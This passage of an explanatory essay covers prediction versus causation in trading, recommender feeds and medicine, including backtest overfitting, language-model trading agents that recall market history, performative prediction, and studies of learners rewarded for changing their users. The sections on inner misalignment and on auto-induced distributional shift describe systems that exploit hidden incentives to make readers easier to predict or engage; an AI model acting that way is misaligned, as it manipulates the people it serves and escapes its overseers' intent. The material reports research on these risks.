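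Treating the bets as independent assumes that whatever makes the forecast wrong about one bank's shares on Monday doesn't also make it wrong about other banks, or about the same bank on Tuesday. A surprise interest-rate rise could violate this assumption, as could a large fund that has to sell everything it owns. Past data can test the assumption only roughly. With 250 days of results, the standard error of a correlation between two bets is about 0.06, six times the 0.01 correlation that was so harmful above. Averaging over many pairs gives a better estimate of past correlation, but future correlation may differ. Sury notes that in the summer of 2025, funds that buy some shares and bet against others lost an estimated 4% in under two months while broad markets rose 8%. He blames crowding, in which many funds hold similar positions.

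A firm can therefore have no theory of why its forecasts work and still depend on an assumption about what moves prices together. The position rule uses that assumption to determine how much the firm bets in total, so checking the accuracy of the forecasts will not reveal a mistake in the assumption.

### How searching produces false patterns

Researchers usually test a trading rule with a *backtest*, a simulation of how it would have traded in the past. Backtests can easily mislead when the pattern is weak, because a useless forecast can look just as good by luck. Over 2,500 bets, a forecast with no predictive value will show a measured correlation of 0.02 or more about one time in six.

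Suppose researchers use ten years of data to test 1,000 unrelated rules, none of which has any value. The measured information ratio of each rule has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. If the researchers tested only one rule, the data would probably expose it as worthless. But the best of the 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, a ratio of about 1.0. Someone who sees only the backtest cannot tell this rule from the genuine system in the coin-toss example. Selecting a rule because it fits the accidents of past data is called *backtest overfitting*.

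A thousand rules is a small number, given that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of Breiman's thirty variables. Software can now also propose a rule, write the code, run the backtest and draft the report. Sury, who has helped build such a system, accepts that faster testing produces more false finds. A stricter pass mark would reduce them, but it can also reject genuine rules. To keep the chance of any false find among 1,000 rules to about 5%, researchers would have to require a ratio of about 1.23 over ten years. A genuine rule with a true ratio of 1.0 would reach that less than a quarter of the time.

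Keeping some years of data out of the search helps, as long as researchers test the rule on them only once. If they adjust the rule after each disappointing result and test it again on the same years, those years become part of the search.

Backtests can also mislead even when only one rule is tested. A test on the companies in today's share index leaves out those that went bankrupt. A test that uses corrected economic figures gives the rule information that nobody had at the time. Most backtests fill orders at recorded prices, although a large order would have changed those prices. All three mistakes tend to make a rule look better than it is.

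### Language models that remember the past

The training text of language models also includes articles about which shares rose and why, so backtesting a language-model agent on earlier years may measure memory instead of forecasting skill. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in five published trading agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023.

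Each agent traded shares from the NASDAQ-100 index in two half-year periods, April to September 2021 and July to December 2024. GPT-4o's training data could have covered the first period but not the second. The market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.79% and 13.35%, but every agent's total return was between 50% and 72% lower in the second. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a risk-free rate by its volatility, were between 51% and 62% lower.

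These results show a large fall in returns, but between 28% and 50% of the earlier return remained, not the "statistical zero" described in the paper's introduction and repeated by Sury. In another of the paper's tests, from July 2024 to June 2025, three systems, each built from several cooperating agents, beat buying and holding on all six assets tested. One of them, TradingAgents, made 59% on Nvidia shares, compared with 28% for holding them. Six assets over one year amount to very few independent bets, so this is poor evidence of skill. In the main comparison, the two half-years had matching market returns but may have differed in other ways, which could explain part of the fall.

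The paper's other experiments give stronger evidence of memory. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023. The models averaged 85% on questions about a share's price on a given day and 93% on questions about how particular events had affected prices. The researchers also changed the information given to the agents, for instance by removing important news or replacing real prices with random ones. The agents still made the same prediction in 69% to 82% of cases. This shows that the information they were given often made little difference, though it doesn't prove that they were remembering, because an agent that always answered "buy" would also make the same prediction each time.

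In a final experiment, Li and colleagues trained two small language models on market data that included the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. Accuracy on data the models had not seen fell by about a fifth.

Sury describes a similar result from a group of his students. They built a strategy that "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly, but it failed as soon as they tested it on data from after the model's training cutoff. He prefers to have language models measure something in a text, such as how much an executive hedges during an earnings call, and to test separately whether the measure predicts returns. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model may have been trained on later commentary about whether the executive was telling the truth.

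Li and colleagues propose having the language model write trading code that uses only the data supplied to it. Their version beat every other system in the one-year test, but that test used the same six assets. Newer models do not solve the problem by themselves, because a later training cutoff leaves less data from after the cutoff for a fair test.

### A pattern that was real until it ended

A trading system can also fail after learning a real pattern, rather than a coincidental or memorized one. Brunnermeier gives the hypothetical example of a bond trader trained on decades of falling interest rates. When rates fall, existing bonds that pay the old, higher rates become more valuable, and long-term bonds gain most. Duration measures this sensitivity. A bond with a duration of 15 gains roughly 15% when rates fall by one percentage point and loses about as much when they rise by one.

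The usual precautions, such as testing only one rule, keeping some years out of the fitting and accounting properly for costs, would not catch this, because rates were falling in the held-out years too. Thirty years contain about 7,500 trading days, but no examples of a long period of rising rates.

Brunnermeier classes this as *inner misalignment*, a mismatch between the objective used in training and the one the trained system in effect pursues. Training rewarded returns, but it could not distinguish a system that seeks returns from one that seeks long-term bonds, since both would have made the same trades until rates turned. An ordinary forecaster could also keep buying long-term bonds after rates turned, without pursuing any objective. Having learned that these bonds tend to gain, it would keep predicting gains after a *distribution shift*, a change in the data that makes past relations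 a poor guide to present ones. Both systems would place the same orders, but people could at least see the forecaster's predictions going wrong.

The position rule offers only partial protection. If rising rates made bond prices twice as volatile, the rule in the share example would cut the ideal holding to a quarter of its size, but the system would still hold bonds as long as the forecast stayed positive. Retraining the system only on recent years would remove old patterns sooner, but it takes about 10,000 independent bets for a measured correlation of 0.02 to be two standard errors from zero. At 2,500 bets a year, that is four years, and rates can change direction much faster.

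## When correlations are enough and when causes are needed

A trading system that keeps buying bonds after interest rates turn fails because its forecasts are no longer accurate. But a system with accurate forecasts can also act badly, because some decisions depend on an action's effects, and a forecast of what usually happens does not show those effects.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Economists who study policy usually try to measure causal effects, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many decisions don't require this. In their example, someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs only a good forecast.

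Their framework splits the value of a decision accordingly. If X₀ is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the action. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so this benefit depends on Y, and estimating it requires a forecast. The remaining term is the benefit from changing the outcome, and estimating it requires the causal effect ∂Y/∂X₀. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so their causal effect is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so only the causal effect matters.

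Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets the pain and little of the benefit. They fitted a regression to 98,090 operations from 2010, using 3,305 inputs from earlier insurance claims. On average, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% did. Giving those operations to eligible patients of moderate risk would avoid an estimated 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

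The example rests on causal assumptions, even though nobody needs to know why these patients die. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. They also had to assume that high-risk patients don't get an unusually large benefit from a new joint, and they checked this by comparing signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, across levels of risk. They could not have used the regression to test either assumption, however accurate it was.

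Where such assumptions hold, the gains can be large. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on prediction algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They found large benefits at no net cost to the government in each case, but saw this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily for wider use of the algorithms.

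Trading is similar to the umbrella case as long as orders are small. Buying £1,000 of a large company's shares barely moves the price, so a price forecast is enough to judge the purchase. An order for £1.5 million does move the price, so the firm also needs to know the effect of its own buying. For a feed, whether a prediction is enough depends on the outcome of interest. A reader can hardly reply to a post without seeing it, so the predicted chance of a reply is nearly the same as the effect of showing the post. That prediction is a poor guide to whether the post makes the reader spend longer on X, because the reader would otherwise have seen something else.

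### Promotions for people who would have bought anyway

Suppose a shop can send 1,000 promotions and has two groups of customers.

| | Buys without promotion | Buys with promotion | Extra sales per 1,000 sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 51% | 10 |
| Group B | 5% | 10% | 50 |

A model that ranks customers by their predicted chance of buying picks group A, whether it predicts purchases with the promotion or without it. Even if both forecasts are exactly right, the shop makes 40 fewer sales than it would by choosing group B. If the promotion is a discount, the shop also gives 510 discounts in group A to gain 10 sales, or 51 per extra sale, compared with two in group B.

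The shop should instead rank customers by the effect of the promotion,

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

where x stands for what the shop knows about a customer, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the customer's purchases with and without the promotion. No one ever sees both for the same person. The standard solution is to withhold the promotion from some customers at random and compare similar people in the two groups.

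Spotify already withholds some recommendations in this way. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used the resulting data to train a model that estimates, for each listener and item, the chance that the person streams the item after a recommendation (p̂₁) and the chance without one (p̂₀). They could not simply subtract one probability from the other, because Spotify counts streams within minutes or hours of a recommendation but allows two days for people to find the item by themselves. Their rule therefore recommends an item only if p̂₁ is above one threshold and p̂₀ below another.

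In a two-week live test on millions of users, the rule cut recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the original recommendations were reaching people who would not otherwise have found the content. The test can't establish this, because Spotify chose the thresholds partly to hit a target for the reduction and didn't try withholding the remaining 93%.

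Still, the test found only modest waste, and a study at Netflix helps explain why ranking by prediction can work better than the shop example suggests. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) compared a viewer's chance of watching a title the system has recommended to them with an average viewer's chance of watching it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to selection, meaning that the chosen viewers were keener on the title anyway, and 6.8% to the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 41.9% arises because recommendations have a larger effect on the viewers the system picks. At Netflix, then, the people most likely to watch also tend to be easier to persuade, the opposite of groups A and B.

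These shares come from a statistical model of demand, and the researchers all had financial ties to Netflix. But they checked the model against a randomised experiment, and its predictions of which titles people switch between correlated at 0.86 with the measured switching. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes how Netflix estimates what a single title adds. The company simulates replacing the title with the next-best recommendation, so the title gets credit only for the difference.

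### Guessing who will respond

Experiments are expensive, so organisations often help the people with the worst predicted outcomes instead. In the shop, this shortcut would mean picking group B, which would seem sensible. The shortcut failed badly in an experiment with more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York, which *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed. Randomly chosen students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

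Reminding only the students least likely to apply would have done very poorly. Reminding those most likely to apply would have done fairly well, and reminding those in the middle would have done best. With the best policy, reminding half the students would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

One simple model that fits this pattern assumes that a reminder raises everyone's log-odds of applying, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount. With an increase of 0.27, which roughly matches the 2017 average, a student with a 50% chance of applying gains about 6.7 percentage points, while students at 5% and 95% gain only 1.4 and 1.1. The model therefore predicts that a reminder helps students who are close to applying more than those who are very unlikely to apply. It also targeted reminders better than a causal forest, a flexible method that estimates the effect for each kind of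 student directly, because the direct estimates were noisy.

The shop would run into the same noise. A few dozen customers are enough to show that group A buys far more often than group B. But to measure the promotion's effect on group A precisely enough that a gain of one percentage point is two standard errors from zero, the shop would need about 20,000 customers with the promotion and 20,000 without. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, found this difficulty in data from five randomised trials, including a job training scheme and an experiment with smaller school classes. When they simulated accurate estimates of the treatment effect by letting the model see part of the outcome in advance, targeting people by effect clearly beat targeting them by risk. Most of the trials didn't have enough data to support such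 estimates. The effect is the right quantity to rank by, but ranking by a good forecast of another quantity, such as risk, can work better than ranking by a bad estimate of the effect.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

A well-known medical case shows how a correct prediction can become dangerous. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

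Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that asthmatics have less risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

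Suppose, using invented numbers, that asthmatic patients have a 5% chance of dying in intensive care and a 15% chance at home, while other patients have an 11% chance under their usual care. If nearly all asthmatic patients go to intensive care, the records show a risk of about 5%, and a model that predicts 5% has correctly estimated p(death | asthma). But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk to asthmatic patients if it sends them home (p(death | asthma, do(home)) in Pearl's notation), which is 15%. If it sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it triples the death rate among its asthmatic patients.

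The case involves *confounding*, which occurs when something influences both an action and its outcome. Comparing people with and without the action then mixes its effect with other differences between them. Asthma affected both the care patients received and their chance of dying, so a researcher who compared patients inside and outside intensive care could misjudge what intensive care does. The risk model could not separate the two influences because none of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia dataset that Caruana and colleagues describe records whether a patient went to intensive care.

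Testing on held-out patients doesn't expose the problem, because doctors gave the asthmatic patients in the test set intensive care too. The error appears only after a distribution shift, when a change in care alters the link between asthma and survival. A shortage of intensive care beds could cause such a shift, and so could doctors following the model's advice.

Hospital care is supposed to affect deaths from pneumonia, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is far from zero. In the seemingly similar problem of joint replacement, the outcome was death from other causes, which surgery hardly affects after the first month.

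The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight and change it. They assumed the neural networks had learned the pattern too, though they never observed it there. They worried more about patterns no one had thought of, for example that pregnant women might look safe because they also receive prompt care. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients, it again linked asthma to lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains those patterns as well.

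Whether such a model is wrong depends on who uses it. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said the original is a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A doctor who is about to change that care needs a repaired version of the model.

### Robust agents must have learned causes

A neural network trained on enough varied data might learn on its own that care protects asthmatic patients. Researchers often discuss this possibility under the name *world model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use the term loosely for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. It helps to distinguish a *policy*, which picks an action, from a model of consequences, which predicts what follows from each action. Two theorems from Google DeepMind researchers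 identify conditions under which a good policy must contain a model of consequences.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, considered an agent that picks an action to raise some known payoff U. They then changed the environment by intervening on its variables, for example by forcing one of them to a fixed value. Each such change is a shift σ, and the agent knows which shift has happened but can't retrain. Its *regret* is the payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy. Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift in a large set:

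E[U | π_σ, σ] ≥ max_π E[U | π, σ] − δ

Then, for almost all such tasks, anyone who can see the agent's choices under these shifts can reconstruct an approximate causal model P′ of the environment P, with

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v that influences the payoff. The error γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In plain words, an agent that copes with every such change must have learned what causes what.

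The umbrella seller from the railway station illustrates the proof. Suppose a large stock pays off whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, and rain never falls from a clear sky. Someone announces that they will force clouds over the station on a fraction q of days and clear skies on the rest. If a perfect seller switches to the large stock at q = 0.5, then 0.5 × p(rain | do(cloud)) = 0.3, so the seller is acting as if clouds bring rain with probability 0.6. An observer can recover the whole causal model by announcing many different mixtures of changes and recording where the seller's choice switches.

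For pneumonia, the theorem implies that a system would have to represent, in effect, how care affects survival in order to keep giving good advice however hospitals changed their care. It does not imply that training produces such a system. If the records come from only one pattern of care, they may not show how care affects survival, and then no method can learn this from them without further assumptions.

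The theorem also does not cover tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment, which include much of what feeds and large traders do. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to sequences of decisions in which actions change the environment.

### Agents with long-range goals must predict consequences

A related theorem replaces changing environments with changing goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and accepts instructions such as "reach this state, then take that action". A goal with n steps in a row has depth n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If P is the true probability that one state follows another after a given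 action, an observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method resembles offering bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot has to choose, with its first move, between the goal that the door opens at most k times in the next 20 pushes and the goal that it opens more than k times. A capable robot chooses the more likely goal. If its choice switches when k is around 7, the door opens about 35% of the time.

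Achieving longer goals requires more accurate knowledge. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.11 at depth 50 but only 0.03 at depth 500. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At depth 50, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 could be nearly 8 in 1,000, or zero. An agent that met this standard in a market could still be badly wrong about the probability of a crash.

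The recovered model also covers less than a full causal model. It predicts what follows from the agent's own actions, but it doesn't show which of two correlated variables, if either, causes the other. A model recovered from a trading agent could predict what usually happens after the agent's orders without showing whether oil prices move airline shares or both respond to something else.

The formula breaks down at depth 1 because n − 1 is zero, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result for a *myopic* agent, one optimised only for the immediate result of each action. They constructed a myopic agent that is optimal whatever the transition probability is, so observing its choices does not usefully narrow down that probability. For example, an agent choosing between two actions makes the same choice whether their chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. It has to know which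 action is better now, but not by how much or what will happen afterwards.

### How far this covers click predictors and short-term traders

Applying Richens and colleagues' result to X's ranking model takes some care, because they were not writing about feeds or markets. The model resembles a myopic agent, since it scores each post by the reader's immediate reactions. But it also outputs the probability of each reaction, so it explicitly forecasts, one step ahead, what happens if X shows a post. The theorem about myopic agents concerns what an agent must have learned to choose as it does, and it doesn't rule out that the agent has learned more.

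X's training objective does not require the model to know how a post changes the reader. The model can predict tonight's replies accurately without representing whether a month of angry arguments makes someone more hostile or drives them off the platform. It might still learn some of this if past changes in a reader's behaviour help it predict the next click. X's engineers can also pursue longer-term aims outside the training objective, by testing different weights and keeping those that increase the time people spend on the platform over weeks.

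A trading system that forecasts the next hour's return and then applies a fixed position rule is in much the same position. Its training requires it to predict the price, but not how other traders will respond to its orders. A reinforcement learner that sells 60,000 shares over a day is different, because its early sales lower the price of its later ones. Training rewards it for taking this into account, and the program in AFM's illustration, which learns to place buy orders before selling, would be exploiting the effect of its own orders on the price. But the reinforcement learner has one goal, and the 2025 theorem applies only to agents that succeed at many. It could learn a habit that works for this goal without learning anything an observer could reuse for another.

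The theorem's other assumptions also fit these systems badly. It requires fixed transition probabilities, but tastes and markets change. It also requires the agent to observe the whole state of its environment, but feeds have no direct data on a reader's mood, and trading systems have none on their rivals' plans.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that a version of the theorem holds when the agent sees only part of the state and acts partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The goals in this version still refer to the true state. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This matters for feeds because engagement is an observation. If X judges a feed by clicks and replies, the feed can be extremely good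 at getting them without representing whether readers are better off.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed the requirement that the agent do well on every goal, and asked only for low regret on average. Nayebi's analysis shows why this says little about a market where the best forecasts are barely better than chance. Suppose a bet on one side wins with probability u and a bet on the other with probability 1 − u. An agent that picks the worse side a fraction w of the time has a regret of

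δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m), where m = |u − ½|

If one side wins 90% of the time, an agent with 5% regret can pick the wrong side at most 5.6% of the time, so it must know which side is better. If the better side wins only 51% of the time, an agent that always picks the wrong one would still meet a 5% limit on this kind of regret, because its regret is 3.9%. In the coin-toss example from the discussion of trading, that agent would turn an expected profit of 2p a bet into an expected loss of 2p. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test.

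### What experiments have found

Evidence for hidden models is strongest in small, closed worlds. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the network's internal activity represented the state of the board. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for boards unlike any in training.

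Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents trained on more data and mastered longer goals, the estimates calculated from their choices became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The test shows that the information was present in the agents' choices, but neither the test nor the theorem shows that the agents used it to plan.

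Studies that look inside a network often train a second program to read information, such as board positions, from the network's activity. Richens and colleagues warn that the knowledge may then lie partly in the second program. The Othello researchers reduced this worry by changing the activity and showing that the network's predictions changed accordingly.

Results from messier domains are less encouraging. Richens and Everitt cite a finding that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues removed or falsified the news and prices given to language-model trading agents. The agents usually made the same prediction anyway, which suggests they were not working out how news moves prices.

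In the Spotify study, the recommender already in use had been trained only on cases in which people received a recommendation. Its high predictions were less reliable than those of a version also trained on cases in which the recommendation was withheld. Vlontzos and colleagues think the original model had mixed up how much people like an item with how much a recommendation influences them. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the extra data might have helped for other reasons. If they are right, the model did not learn the effect of recommendations from a very large record of what people did after receiving them, and began to learn it only when Spotify added examples of people who had received none.

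## When the system's actions change its data

Spotify could estimate the effect of a recommendation only because it had withheld some recommendations at random. Without such records, each new version of a recommender is trained on reactions to what the previous version showed. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's actions shape its later training data. Those actions determine which reactions the system records, and they can also change the people or prices it predicts.

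### Seeing only what it chose to show

A reader might click on 10% of football posts and 10% of chess posts if shown both. From a small first sample, the feed's model estimates 12% for football and 8% for chess, so the feed shows only football. More data soon brings the football estimate down to 10%. That is still above 8%, so the feed never shows chess and the chess estimate never improves. Because the model only gets data on posts the feed shows, it corrects its overestimates but can keep its underestimates indefinitely.

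*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes exposure bias, where a missing click may mean that a person didn't want an item or that they never saw it. The paper adds that people whose tastes the model predicts badly get less relevant recommendations and engage less, which leaves the model with less data to learn from.

The usual remedy is to show some items that the model would not rank highly, as X does when it boosts a post that few people have seen. The resulting data can have a large effect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that a temporary boost for one kind of video on a short-video platform changed what the system recommended, and raised use of the platform, for weeks after the boost ended.

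In the chess example, the reader likes chess as much as before. The problem is harder when the predictions also change what people do.

### When a prediction changes its own outcome

*Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts, because people or markets respond to the actions based on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, which seems to confirm the judgement.

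A trading firm can run into the same problem. Suppose a worthless signal leads the firm to buy a company's shares, and its own buying lifts the price by 0.03% within the hour. In the data used for retraining, the signal will then come before a price rise. The firm would struggle to profit from this pattern, because selling the shares would push the price back down.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D, and training looks for the parameters θ with the smallest expected loss. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when the system acts on the model with parameters θ. In Pearl's terms, this is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model to θ. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

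PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case, consisting of inputs and an outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error. There are now two ways for a model to be the best. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk:

θ_opt = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that it has itself produced:

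θ_st = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_st)

The term argmin_θ means the value of θ that minimizes the expression after it. The formulas differ only in where the data come from. The search for an optimal model accounts for how changing θ changes the data. A stable model only has to do better than other models on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

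### An accurate model that doubled the click rate

Take a feed that predicts the rate θ at which a reader will click on posts about some topic. A higher prediction gives the topic a better place in the feed, and seeing more of it makes the reader keener. Let the actual click rate be

0.2 + 0.5θ

The first model predicts a click rate of 0, but the reader's actual rate is 0.2. Retraining sets the next prediction to 0.2, which raises the click rate to 0.3. Further rounds give predictions of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. The sequence settles at 0.4, because a prediction of 0.4 produces a click rate of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

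The final model is right on average and would pass a test on fresh data. But the click rate is twice what it was when the model predicted zero. The records would look the same for a reader who had always clicked 40% of the time regardless of the feed, so the model's accuracy doesn't show whether the feed influenced anyone. The platform could tell the two readers apart by changing the prediction for some people and seeing whether their click rate moved with it. Telling them apart from the stream of data alone is harder, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats this as a separate research problem.

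Retraining settles down here because the reader responds only moderately. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition that uses three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when θ changes by one unit. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one distribution has to move to become the other.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as θ varies. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum.
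- β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change, whether θ or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the click example, ε is 0.5 and the distance to the stable model halves each round, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

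When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, drivers might avoid a road whenever an app forecasts a jam and crowd onto it whenever the app doesn't. If the outcome is 0 (clear) for any forecast of at least one half and 1 (jammed) for any lower forecast, retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, because no stable model exists.

The theorem also assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere in the model's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) deals with this by restating the framework in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

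### Why the optimal model may be worse for the reader

The stable click model does not have the lowest performative risk. If the company scores it on single posts, with 1 for a click and 0 for none, and the click rate is p = 0.2 + 0.5θ, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − θ)² = 0.2 + 0.1θ

The first term on the left is the unavoidable noise in single clicks, and the second comes from the model's own error. The total is 0.24 at the stable point but only 0.20 with a prediction of zero, even though that prediction is 20 percentage points too low. Someone who clicks 20% of the time is easier to predict than someone who clicks 40% of the time, and here that advantage outweighs the error. The performatively optimal model therefore stays wrong and keeps the reader predictable. If the company wanted clicks instead of accuracy, its best prediction would be 1, which would raise the click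 rate to 0.7.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models can't be further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss changes with the outcome. In the click example this limit is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. That is a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is strong only when the system has little influence. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. This approach makes sense for a bank whose applicants adjust their finances to look creditworthy. For a feed, it would mean choosing a model partly for its effect on readers, which the people overseeing it may want to prevent.

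The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the company deploys it. This assumption fails if a year of reading a feed permanently changes a reader, because going back to the old model would not restore the reader's old behavior.

### Rewarding a learner for changing its users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can gain from *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates, which may make its click predictions more accurate.

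Both the score and the training method affect whether a learner takes the second route. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited data and capacity. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the score stays the same.

They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the current round's reward, so the agents should have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

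The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often cooperated. No agent's training accounted for future rewards, but agents that had happened to cooperate were already benefiting when the selection step compared scores, so it copied them.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm run here without a population, also failed. Although it too was set to value only the present, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for earlier cooperation. The agent learned this correlation between cooperating and high rewards, even though cooperating always lowered the reward for the current round.

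Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made a simulated user more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps, and sooner with population-based training. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, so weak learners seemed unable to exploit it. The simulation is evidence that the training method can affect how far learners exploit a shift available to all of them, but not that real readers change in this way, because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation.

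One possible fix is to rotate learners through copies of the environment, so that none stays long enough to benefit from changing it. This mostly worked in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

X's ranking model predicts immediate reactions, so its training should not reward it for making users easier to engage over time. But platforms also test variants on separate groups of users and keep those that perform best. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Selecting variants this way resembles population-based training. If a variant gradually makes its users easier to engage, its results improve, because the same people stay in its group. The strength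 of this effect on real platforms is unknown, and users have little time to change in an experiment that lasts a few days.

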